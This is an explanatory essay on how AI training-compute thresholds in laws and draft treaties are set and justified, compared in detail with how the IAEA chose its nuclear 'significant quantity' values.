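# Justifying an AI compute threshold without an underlying physical constant

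## What a compute threshold counts and what an agreement asks of it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, used to train an AI model, above which a rule applies. The European Union has written one into law, and several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would ban or monitor training above a chosen amount. The drafts borrow much from nuclear arms control, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plan their work around a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. That figure derives from the mass needed for a bomb. AI inspectors would instead check whether training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10²⁴, but no known scientific law makes a model dangerous just above that number and safe just below it. Anyone proposing such a threshold has to justify it some other way and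 persuade governments that distrust each other to rely on it.

### Counting operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

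An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. Most of the computation usually happens in pretraining, when a developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The count excludes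 inference, which is running the finished model for its users.

There are two common ways to estimate the total. One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the arithmetic of a single token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards costs about four operations more. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines that explain the EU's AI Act to developers, applies the formula to an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

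6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The formula suits models that use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N has to count only the parameters used, or the estimate will be far too high.

The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice (chips spend much of their time waiting for data). Another of the Commission's examples took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, whose peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s, at an assumed utilisation of 50%:

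370,000 × 3,600 s × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This second model has only a billion parameters, yet it took almost nine times as much compute as the first, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to the total. For a treaty, it matters more who can calculate that total. A developer knows N and D and can calculate C before the run begins. An outsider would have to see the code and data to confirm N or D, but an inspector can check the traces left by chips, hours and electricity without seeing either.

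### What goes into the total

No standard method of counting compute existed when Heim and Koessler wrote, but they did not think this mattered much. The compute of the largest pretraining runs was growing about fourfold a year, so even a disagreement by a factor of two amounted to six months of growth. Their reasoning holds up if the threshold only selects models for closer review. It is less convincing if crossing the threshold breaches a treaty, because a government will then want to know exactly which operations count.

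Rules for counting operations differ in how they treat numerical precision. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and they work faster when the numbers are shorter. The European Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation is worth two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations is below a limit of 10²⁴ by the Commission's count but exceeds it under the draft treaty, which counts the run as 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

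Much of the computing around a training run never updates the final model's parameters, so the European Commission has had to make many rules about what to count. Its general rule is to include whatever contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If an experiment in generating such data fails and the developer discards the results, its compute doesn't count, because the experiment helped only through what people learned from it. Compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download is also excluded, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public data. Safety testing and the training of auxiliary models that grade attempts during reinforcement learning are exempt too.

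The exemption for distillation would worry a treaty's drafters most. Distillation trains a student model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of a teacher model, and the Commission does not count the compute used to produce the teacher toward the student's total. A student could therefore gain some of the ability of a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher and still count as a 10²⁴ FLOP model.

Outside observers also cannot see some of these distinctions. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. The Commission does not count the recomputation, but the chips still perform it, so a meter attached to them would show more activity than an honest developer had declared.

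Experts disagree about whether to count post-training compute. The AI Act includes it. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, for three reasons: the published scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's prediction error, describe pretraining; fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to the compute used; and developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The second reason is weaker now that developers have begun to put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also concede that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so its effect can be much larger than its share of the compute suggests.

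The European Commission's rule for modified models shows how much freedom regulators have in choosing a threshold. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties, as an indicative criterion, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission uses a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters, so a fixed amount would treat large and small models unequally. Its only reason for choosing a third is that it expects a change of this size to be significant. The threshold also rises with the original model's training compute, so someone modifying a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP can use almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the criterion applies. That is almost twice the amount at which the AI Act presumes that a new model poses "systemic risk".

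Other drafters chose fixed thresholds. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a separate covered model once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. A team that used 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model originally trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would not become a provider in Europe, but it would have used ten times the treaty's limit.

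### From harm to chips

Governments want to prevent harms such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, or a system that its developers can no longer control. Compute is only indirectly related to such harms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three points at which a rule can apply.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. US aviation regulators, for example, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and requires extra safety measures once a model can do it. A compute threshold measures only the computing resources used in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes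 a pause on large training runs, argues that risk is the right quantity in principle but that estimates of it are still too unreliable to base decisions on. Capabilities are easier to evaluate, and compute is easier still, though it is a "very imperfect proxy". The paper accepts this limitation because AI lacks the historical data and known failure modes that let aviation regulators quantify risk.

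An inspector can see chips, which are linked to harm through FLOP, effective compute and capability, but each of these is only loosely related to the next. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency that developers have gained since some reference date.

The harm a capability does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Capability follows compute only roughly. Heim and Koessler point out that prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, while particular abilities can appear in jumps, or at least seem to. A developer can also increase capability after training by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ with enough inference, and notes that existing legal thresholds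 don't address inference.

Raw FLOP also doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms, which let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model. Effective compute would correct for this, and Heim and Koessler consider it the better proxy, but it is much harder to measure. Measuring it would be even harder in an agreement between rivals, because it depends on techniques that developers keep secret.

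Inspection is conceivable only because of the last step, from FLOP to chips. A cluster's size limits how many operations it can perform in a given time. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At peak speed, such a cluster needs about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. If inspectors knew where all the larger clusters were, they could therefore rule out most large violations elsewhere without examining any training runs. They could infer less from the chips alone inside monitored facilities, because the same hardware can train a forbidden model or serve customers with a permitted one.

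### Scrutiny or prohibition

A compute threshold for deciding which models regulators should examine can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. The AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. If the model turns out to be harmless, the loss is some money and staff time. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute this way, as an "initial filter", and then to decide what happens next based on capability evaluations. Koessler and colleagues say explicitly that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

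The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a prohibition threshold, called the Strict Threshold, at 10²⁴ FLOP and a monitoring threshold at 10²². A run between the two may start only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so they use compute as "an available proxy".

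The disagreement seems to be about when the danger begins. If it begins with release or use, a developer can train the model, test it and then decide whether to release or use it, and compute is only needed to identify which models are worth testing. But if the model's mere existence may be catastrophic, because it could escape control or be stolen, testing after training is too late, and the rule has to be based on a quantity known before training. Scher and colleagues hold the second view. Someone who holds the first has much less reason to accept a ban based on compute, however well the threshold is chosen.

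The two uses also call for different thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements warrant a higher threshold, so that fewer harmless models are subject to them. Yet the draft treaty's ban starts at a tenth of the level at which the EU requires evaluations. Its drafters defend the low limit on the grounds that they do not know at what scale models become dangerous, and that setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

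The accounting also matters again under a ban. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute within a margin of 30%, which is reasonable for a duty to report. Under a prohibition at 10²⁴, a state could declare a run at 8 × 10²³ that, within that margin, used 1.04 × 10²⁴. A rival state would have to decide whether this was an estimation error or a violation.

### What states would have to show each other

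*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that domestic regimes in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, without an independent technical means of checking them. Rival states would be unlikely to accept such figures from each other. *The Closing Window* (2026) says an agreement built around a training limit would require them to prohibit runs above it, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the limit less effective, and let other states verify all this.

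In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into two problems. Inspectors have to establish that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and that no undeclared uses exist in known or hidden data centres. The threshold in the agreement then sets the smallest event that inspectors must be able to catch. Baker and colleagues also warn that proof that a model used fewer than X operations is no evidence that X was the right number, so the choice of X needs a separate justification.

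Heim and Koessler's case for compute in domestic regulation rests on several features, among them that it tracks risk, is easy to measure and is open to outside verification. A treaty between rivals needs these too, but it also needs a number that lasts and that both sides will sign. This gives five tests for any proposed figure:

1. Does it track danger? Runs above the figure should be markedly more likely to produce a dangerous model than runs below it.
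2. Can inspectors measure it? Two parties who examine the same run should arrive at nearly the same number, preferably before the run has finished.
3. Can they detect a breach? This has to hold against a state that hides its chips as well as against one that misreports their use.
4. Does it stay valid? A figure that fits this year's methods may be much too generous for those of a few years later.
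5. Can rivals agree on it? The leading state and the one behind it must both prefer the number to having no agreement, and must both trust the way of counting.

Improving a threshold on one test can easily make it worse on another. Lowering it leaves more room for error about where danger starts, but also means that a violation takes fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden facilities become very hard to find once a violation needs only a small number of chips. Revising the threshold often would keep it up to date but reopen the negotiation each time.

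## How the IAEA set its significant quantity, and how much of it is physics

The significant quantity begins with the physics of fission. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and usually two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape before splitting another nucleus. Fission happens throughout a piece of metal but neutrons escape only through its surface, and a bigger piece has less surface per kilogram, so above a certain size the reaction sustains itself. The critical mass is the smallest mass at which this happens, for a given shape, density and surroundings.

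The published critical mass for a bare sphere of metal at ordinary density is about 10 kilograms for plutonium-239 and about 50 kilograms for uranium-235. Any competent laboratory would get nearly the same numbers. A weapon can use less, because compressing the metal or surrounding it with a layer that reflects escaping neutrons lowers the mass needed. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. How much less a weapon can use depends on the designer's skill, so setting a single figure for all states requires assuming a particular level of skill.

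### The definition and the values

In the 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA defines the significant quantity as roughly how much nuclear material it takes before nobody can rule out that its owner could make a nuclear explosive from it. The same document lists the values, together with estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

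| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | the same |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | the same |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

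The conversion times for the first three materials rise to one to three months if the material is still inside used reactor fuel. The IAEA calls those three "direct-use" materials. The others are "indirect-use", so a state would first have to enrich them or convert them in a reactor.

The Glossary warns against confusing these figures with critical masses. The plutonium value is about four-fifths of the bare-sphere critical mass and the value for highly enriched uranium is about half, so the values are not a fixed fraction of critical mass. The 8 kilograms also applies to any mixture of plutonium isotopes that is less than 80% plutonium-238, even though the critical mass changes with the mixture. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as equivalent to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, but 10 tonnes contain about 71.

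Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how thoroughly to check a facility. They want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more there, either between two physical stocktakings or in a single step during the year. A standard safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, apart from small exemptions, and diverting any of it to a weapon is a breach, even if the amount is far below 8 kilograms. By contrast, the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would use 10²⁴ FLOP both to define a violation and to set what inspectors have to detect.

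### Where the values came from

The model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but its drafters defined neither term. Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the job of defining them went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts who advise the IAEA. The panel, which spent several years on the task, decided that the objective needed four numbers: how much material matters, how soon inspectors must notice a loss, how likely they must be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm.

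The panel proposed values for all four in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The agency listed 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium and 75 for low-enriched uranium in its first Safeguards Glossary, published in 1980, and neither figure has changed since. The IAEA (2001) stated in the introduction to a later edition that the Glossary has "no legal status".

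The IAEA took its direct-use figures from a 1967 United Nations document, as Cochran and Paine (1995) point out in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The agency called the figures "threshold amounts", meaning roughly the amount of material needed for one nuclear device, and said they included unavoidable manufacturing losses. It had in mind a state building its first nuclear weapon. In a footnote, it acknowledged that nuclear-weapon states had sophisticated techniques for using much less material, but it set these aside as special cases.

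Cochran explains that officials usually took 5 or 6 kilograms of plutonium as the minimum for a first, unsophisticated bomb, and that the IAEA reached 8 kilograms by adding an allowance for losses. These losses occur because converting plutonium compounds into metal and machining the metal leave residues and scrap. If the finished weapon needs 6 kilograms, starting with 8 lets its makers lose a quarter of their plutonium. The allowance is therefore a judgement about workmanship.

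Diplomacy was also involved early. In a paper from nearly fifty years ago, since declassified, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, described a State Department cable that proposed numerical criteria for safeguarding plutonium and uranium. Other officials revised the draft for three weeks without the NRC, and the State Department sent it without the NRC's clearance, two days before discussions began in Europe. The administration wanted an American position on record before it talked to the IAEA and to Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The deadline for settling the proposed criteria was therefore diplomatic, though that doesn't make them wrong.

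### The case that the figures are too high

In August 1994 the NRDC asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities for direct-use materials to about an eighth, or 1 kilogram for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. German authorities had recently seized plutonium apparently smuggled from Russia, and newspapers were describing the amounts as small fractions of what a bomb needs.

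Cochran and Paine mainly object to the assumption that the bomb-maker has little technical skill. American designers already knew by the early 1950s how to use much less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb contained, and Cochran and Paine think enough has since been published that such methods are no longer limited to nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors also work in Japan and Germany, where it would be odd to assume so little skill. The allowance for losses also seems imprudent to them, because a state could recover much of the scrap.

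Cochran and Paine also argue that a state could take a little material from each of several plants, so they would set the figure well below the amount needed for one weapon. This is a reasonable way to choose a detection target, but it makes their 1 kilogram partly a safety margin, not just an estimate of what a bomb requires. They count devices far less powerful than the Nagasaki bomb as nuclear weapons, and governments can't decide from physics alone how small an explosion to worry about.

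Weapons experts disagreed about whether to lower the plutonium value. Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime government adviser, told the New York Times that it should come down to 4 kilograms, or perhaps somewhat lower. William Quirk of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory thought lowering it made sense if economically feasible, whether the right number was 4, 2 or 1 kilograms. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design work at Los Alamos, disagreed vehemently. He accepted that sophisticated designers could manage with less but doubted that terrorists could, and called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

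In February 1994 the US Energy Department, which makes America's nuclear weapons, declared that 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough to make one. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that this "all but confirmed" the view that the IAEA's threshold is too high. The report cautioned that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because only the IAEA's includes an allowance for losses, but agreed that a bomb-maker could recover much of the lost material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) instead attributes the gap to the department and the IAEA assuming different adversaries.

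Other American rules use lower figures still. Cochran and Paine describe the NRC's "formula quantity", at which a licensed site has to meet the strictest requirements for guarding and accounting for its material. A site reaches it when

(grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 and plutonium) ≥ 5,000

where the uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Plutonium alone therefore reaches it at 2 kilograms, and uranium-235 alone at 5.

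| Source of the figure | Purpose | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | planning inspections | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| US Energy Department, 1994 | stating what suffices for a weapon | 4 kg | no figure given |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | strictest protection of licensed sites | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| NRDC proposal, 1994 | planning inspections | 1 kg | 3 kg |

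These figures can differ without the agencies disagreeing about physics. A plant should guard even less than a bomb's worth of plutonium, since thieves can come back. But the agencies have also chosen different ratios for the relative danger of plutonium and uranium-235. Judging by bare-sphere critical masses, a gram of plutonium is equivalent to about 5 grams of uranium-235. The IAEA's values imply about 3.1 grams, and the NRC's formula uses 2.5.

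A 2016 review by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, which Moore recommends, is less one-sided than the NRDC's critique. They compared the IAEA's values with the categories national regulators use, and found that safeguards may be too loose for some materials while the accounting for others is disproportionately strict. If so, cutting every value by the same factor would also tighten rules that are already too strict.

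### The IAEA's reasons and the cost of a lower figure

Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, replied to the NRDC in September 1994 that the values went back to analyses more than 25 years old, but that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly and each time found too little justification for a change. Each review had considered the mass of material, its isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards. Pellaud also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, so their protection does not abruptly end below 8 kilograms.

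A few weeks earlier, IAEA spokesman David Kyd had been blunter, telling the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," Kyd said, and they preferred the higher values partly because lower ones would make inspections substantially more expensive. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspecting about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries, and Kyd thought the cost could easily double. Kyd's remarks are compatible with Pellaud's letter, which listed cost among the factors, because member states can prefer a figure they are willing to pay for even if it overestimates what a bomb needs.

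Moore's explanation of the cost is simple. Inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Suppose that an operator could remove plutonium unnoticed at a rate of r kilograms a month. The longest acceptable gap between inspections would then be

T = SQ / r

where SQ is the significant quantity. Halving SQ from 8 kilograms to 4 halves T, so inspectors have to come about twice as often. Moore says that this would have a huge impact on the budget of an agency that is chronically underfunded, and so any change to the value becomes a politically charged matter among member states.

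The doubling is only a rule of thumb. The timing of inspections also depends on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into weapon parts, which changing the significant quantity would not affect. But there would also be some costs beyond the extra visits. The Office of Technology Assessment expected more frequent inspections at small facilities in states that hold less than one significant quantity under the present definition.

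Measurement would be a greater difficulty at large plants, as Cochran and Paine show with a hypothetical fuel factory that handles 700 kilograms of plutonium a year. About 15 kilograms stays behind in the equipment each year, and the operators can measure this residue only to within about 10%. Their uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year, so it takes about five years to approach the present significant quantity:

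0.1 × 15 kg × 5 = 7.5 kg

With a significant quantity of 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year. The IAEA would then have to ask for a shutdown so that workers could clean out the equipment and weigh what was in it. Cochran and Paine see this as a reason to demand the lower figure, since several bombs' worth of plutonium could otherwise go missing within the margin of error. For a plant's owner, it would mean a halt in production every year. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British company that extracts plutonium from used fuel, told the New York Times that the proposal would "drive the economics haywire", and suspected that its real aim was to close the industry down.

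Inspectors could not reliably detect the loss of even 8 kilograms of plutonium at the largest plants. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, inspectors using the accounting methods of the time could not be highly confident of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that processed much more than about 100 tonnes of used fuel annually. Japan was building such a plant at Rokkasho. Lowering the 8-kilogram figure would have required new measuring techniques there, and even those might not have been good enough.

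The IAEA had little money for the extra inspections that a lower value would require. Its members had held the safeguards budget to roughly zero real growth since 1985, and many would accept an increase only if spending on technical assistance also rose. The Office of Technology Assessment says cost was a major reason the United States, the largest contributor, had not pressed for a lower value. It also doubted that this would be the best use of new money, because most of the extra inspections would take place at declared sites in countries with large civilian programmes. Iraq had carried out its main effort to build a bomb at undeclared sites. This seems the best argument for leaving the figure alone, and it would hold even if the NRDC were entirely right about how little material a bomb needs.

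Cochran noted in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept IAEA inspections less frequent than the agency's existing targets. Those targets are lenient. The agency estimates that plutonium metal could be made into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, but its inspectors aim to detect a removal within a month.

### The line at 20% enrichment

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and at 20% the IAEA reclassifies the material as highly enriched and applies much stricter rules. At exactly 20%, one significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which comes in 125 kilograms of uranium. Just below 20% it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, in about 375 kilograms of uranium. The IAEA also aims to detect a diversion of fresh material within one month if it is enriched to 20% or more, and within one year if it is below 20%.

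Critical mass rises steeply but smoothly as the share of uranium-235 falls, with no jump at 20%, and uranium at 19.9% behaves almost exactly like uranium at 20%. The IAEA sets a larger significant quantity for uranium below 20% because it assumes a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a weapon, which takes time and equipment. Cochran calculates that 375 kilograms of 20% uranium would yield about 80 kilograms at weapons grade, containing three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. A state that diverted one significant quantity from just below the line could therefore enrich it into three.

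For a long time this mattered little to the power industry, because ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%. Many designs for small reactors now call for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, defines HALEU as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. In June 2024 Kemp, Lyman, Garwin and two colleagues argued in *Science* that HALEU is usable in weapons without further enrichment. *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), a press release from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group where Lyman works, presented this as contradicting a widely held assumption. If the argument is right, uranium near the top of the HALEU range is wrongly labelled "indirect-use".

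Salem (2024) reported in *ANS blasts Science over weaponizable HALEU story* that the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, was "unconvinced" that HALEU could lead to a surge in proliferation. Both sides agreed that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, should evaluate the risk, according to Hruby (2025) in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*. Hruby planned to commission a study from the National Academies. She listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as factors to consider, and a rule based on enrichment alone covers only one of these.

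Lyman returned to the subject in November 2025. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns about high-assay low-enriched uranium fuel* (2025) presents the declassified document about the State Department's cable as evidence that reactors fuelled with uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% urgently need an international review. Moore's December article responds to Lyman's. Moore praises it but objects to its description of the significant quantity as roughly the material for one Nagasaki-type weapon, and also rejects the common description of it as the minimum for a bomb. Moore treats it as a parameter for planning inspections. Moore does share Lyman's underlying worry. If a state can divert enough material for a weapon without being detected, Moore argues, the system arguably has a "hole", and member states should keep reassessing whether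 the risk of leaving the values unchanged has become too great.

Meanwhile, HALEU is coming into use. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that in July 2026, in a third round of allocations, the US government conditionally committed HALEU to a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and to a small reactor that Radiant Industries is developing for the US Air Force. As more organisations handle uranium enriched to just under 20%, it matters more whether 20% is the right place for the line.

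### What physics supplies and what people chose

Physics gives the IAEA a lower bound. For any density and reflector that a designer can achieve, there is a mass below which the weapon will not work. A gram of plutonium, for example, cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Physics also gives an order of magnitude. The IAEA's plutonium value and the one proposed by its harshest critics differ by a factor of eight, but both are on the scale of kilograms, and nobody has argued for a value on the scale of grams or tonnes.

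The physical quantities, such as the critical mass of plutonium, also stay the same over time. Knowledge of how to build weapons with less plutonium has spread, but by the early 1950s American designers had already made most of the reductions that Cochran and Paine describe. If the 8 kilograms was too high when the advisory group recommended it in 1977, it is too high by about the same factor now. That is a large part of why member states could postpone the argument for decades, and a fixed amount of training compute lacks this advantage.

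The IAEA and its member states chose the values from within the range that physics allows. The IAEA assumed a first-time bomb-maker who would lose much of the starting material, and it applies that assumption equally to Japan and to a state with little nuclear industry. Treating them differently would be hard to justify, because the IAEA's statute forbids it to discriminate between members. It rounded the results to 8, 25 and 75 kg, and set the quantity for uranium enriched to just below 20% at three times the quantity for uranium just above 20%. Its member states later weighed the cost of more inspections against the risk of missing a smaller diversion, and kept the existing values.

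## Compute figures in laws and treaty proposals, and the reasons given for them

Legislators set the compute figures in today's laws near the amount used by the most advanced models at the time, or copied a figure that others had set that way. Nobody derived these figures from a measurement of how dangerous models are. Treaty drafters rely more on precaution, and the ceilings they propose differ by a factor of a thousand.

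### Laws that follow the frontier

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³. Both numbers were stopgaps until the Commerce Department could write technical criteria, and the order contains no reason for either. The most likely explanation for 10²⁶ is that it was just above the training compute of any existing model. The largest publicly known model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and the research group Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

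The European Union's legislators stated the principle that the AI Act's extra duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Regulators presume that a model qualifies once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2023, GPT-4 and very few other models met that threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above it, from 12 developers. The threshold no longer separates the most advanced models from the rest, though it may still identify models worth evaluating.

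California and New York use the compute threshold from Biden's executive order on AI, although the order is no longer in force and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace the figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to that order. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

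| Rule | Compute figure | Revenue test | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | none | report training runs and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none | notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year for "large" developers | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
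| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The revenue tests spare small companies the main costs, so the compute figure is not their only protection. A treaty could hardly use such tests, because a military laboratory has no revenue.

### Whether 10²⁵ is still the frontier

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes federal safety rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The rules would apply only to companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rules would cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

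In October a draft bill based on these ideas leaked. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text under which outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days and a federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The draft keeps the 10²⁵ figure and counts fine-tuning toward it. But it defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or started training such a model, and uses the $500 million revenue test only to mark off a second tier of larger companies. The "Findings" section, where American bills usually give their reasons, is empty.

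David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the figure in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the cutoff was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

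Anthropic's public response to critics of the draft dealt mainly with other matters. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, addressed complaints about overriding state laws, the burden of proof for blocking a model, and how much harm would justify a block. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Its latest published position on small developers, from June, is that revenue and spending tests should exempt them.

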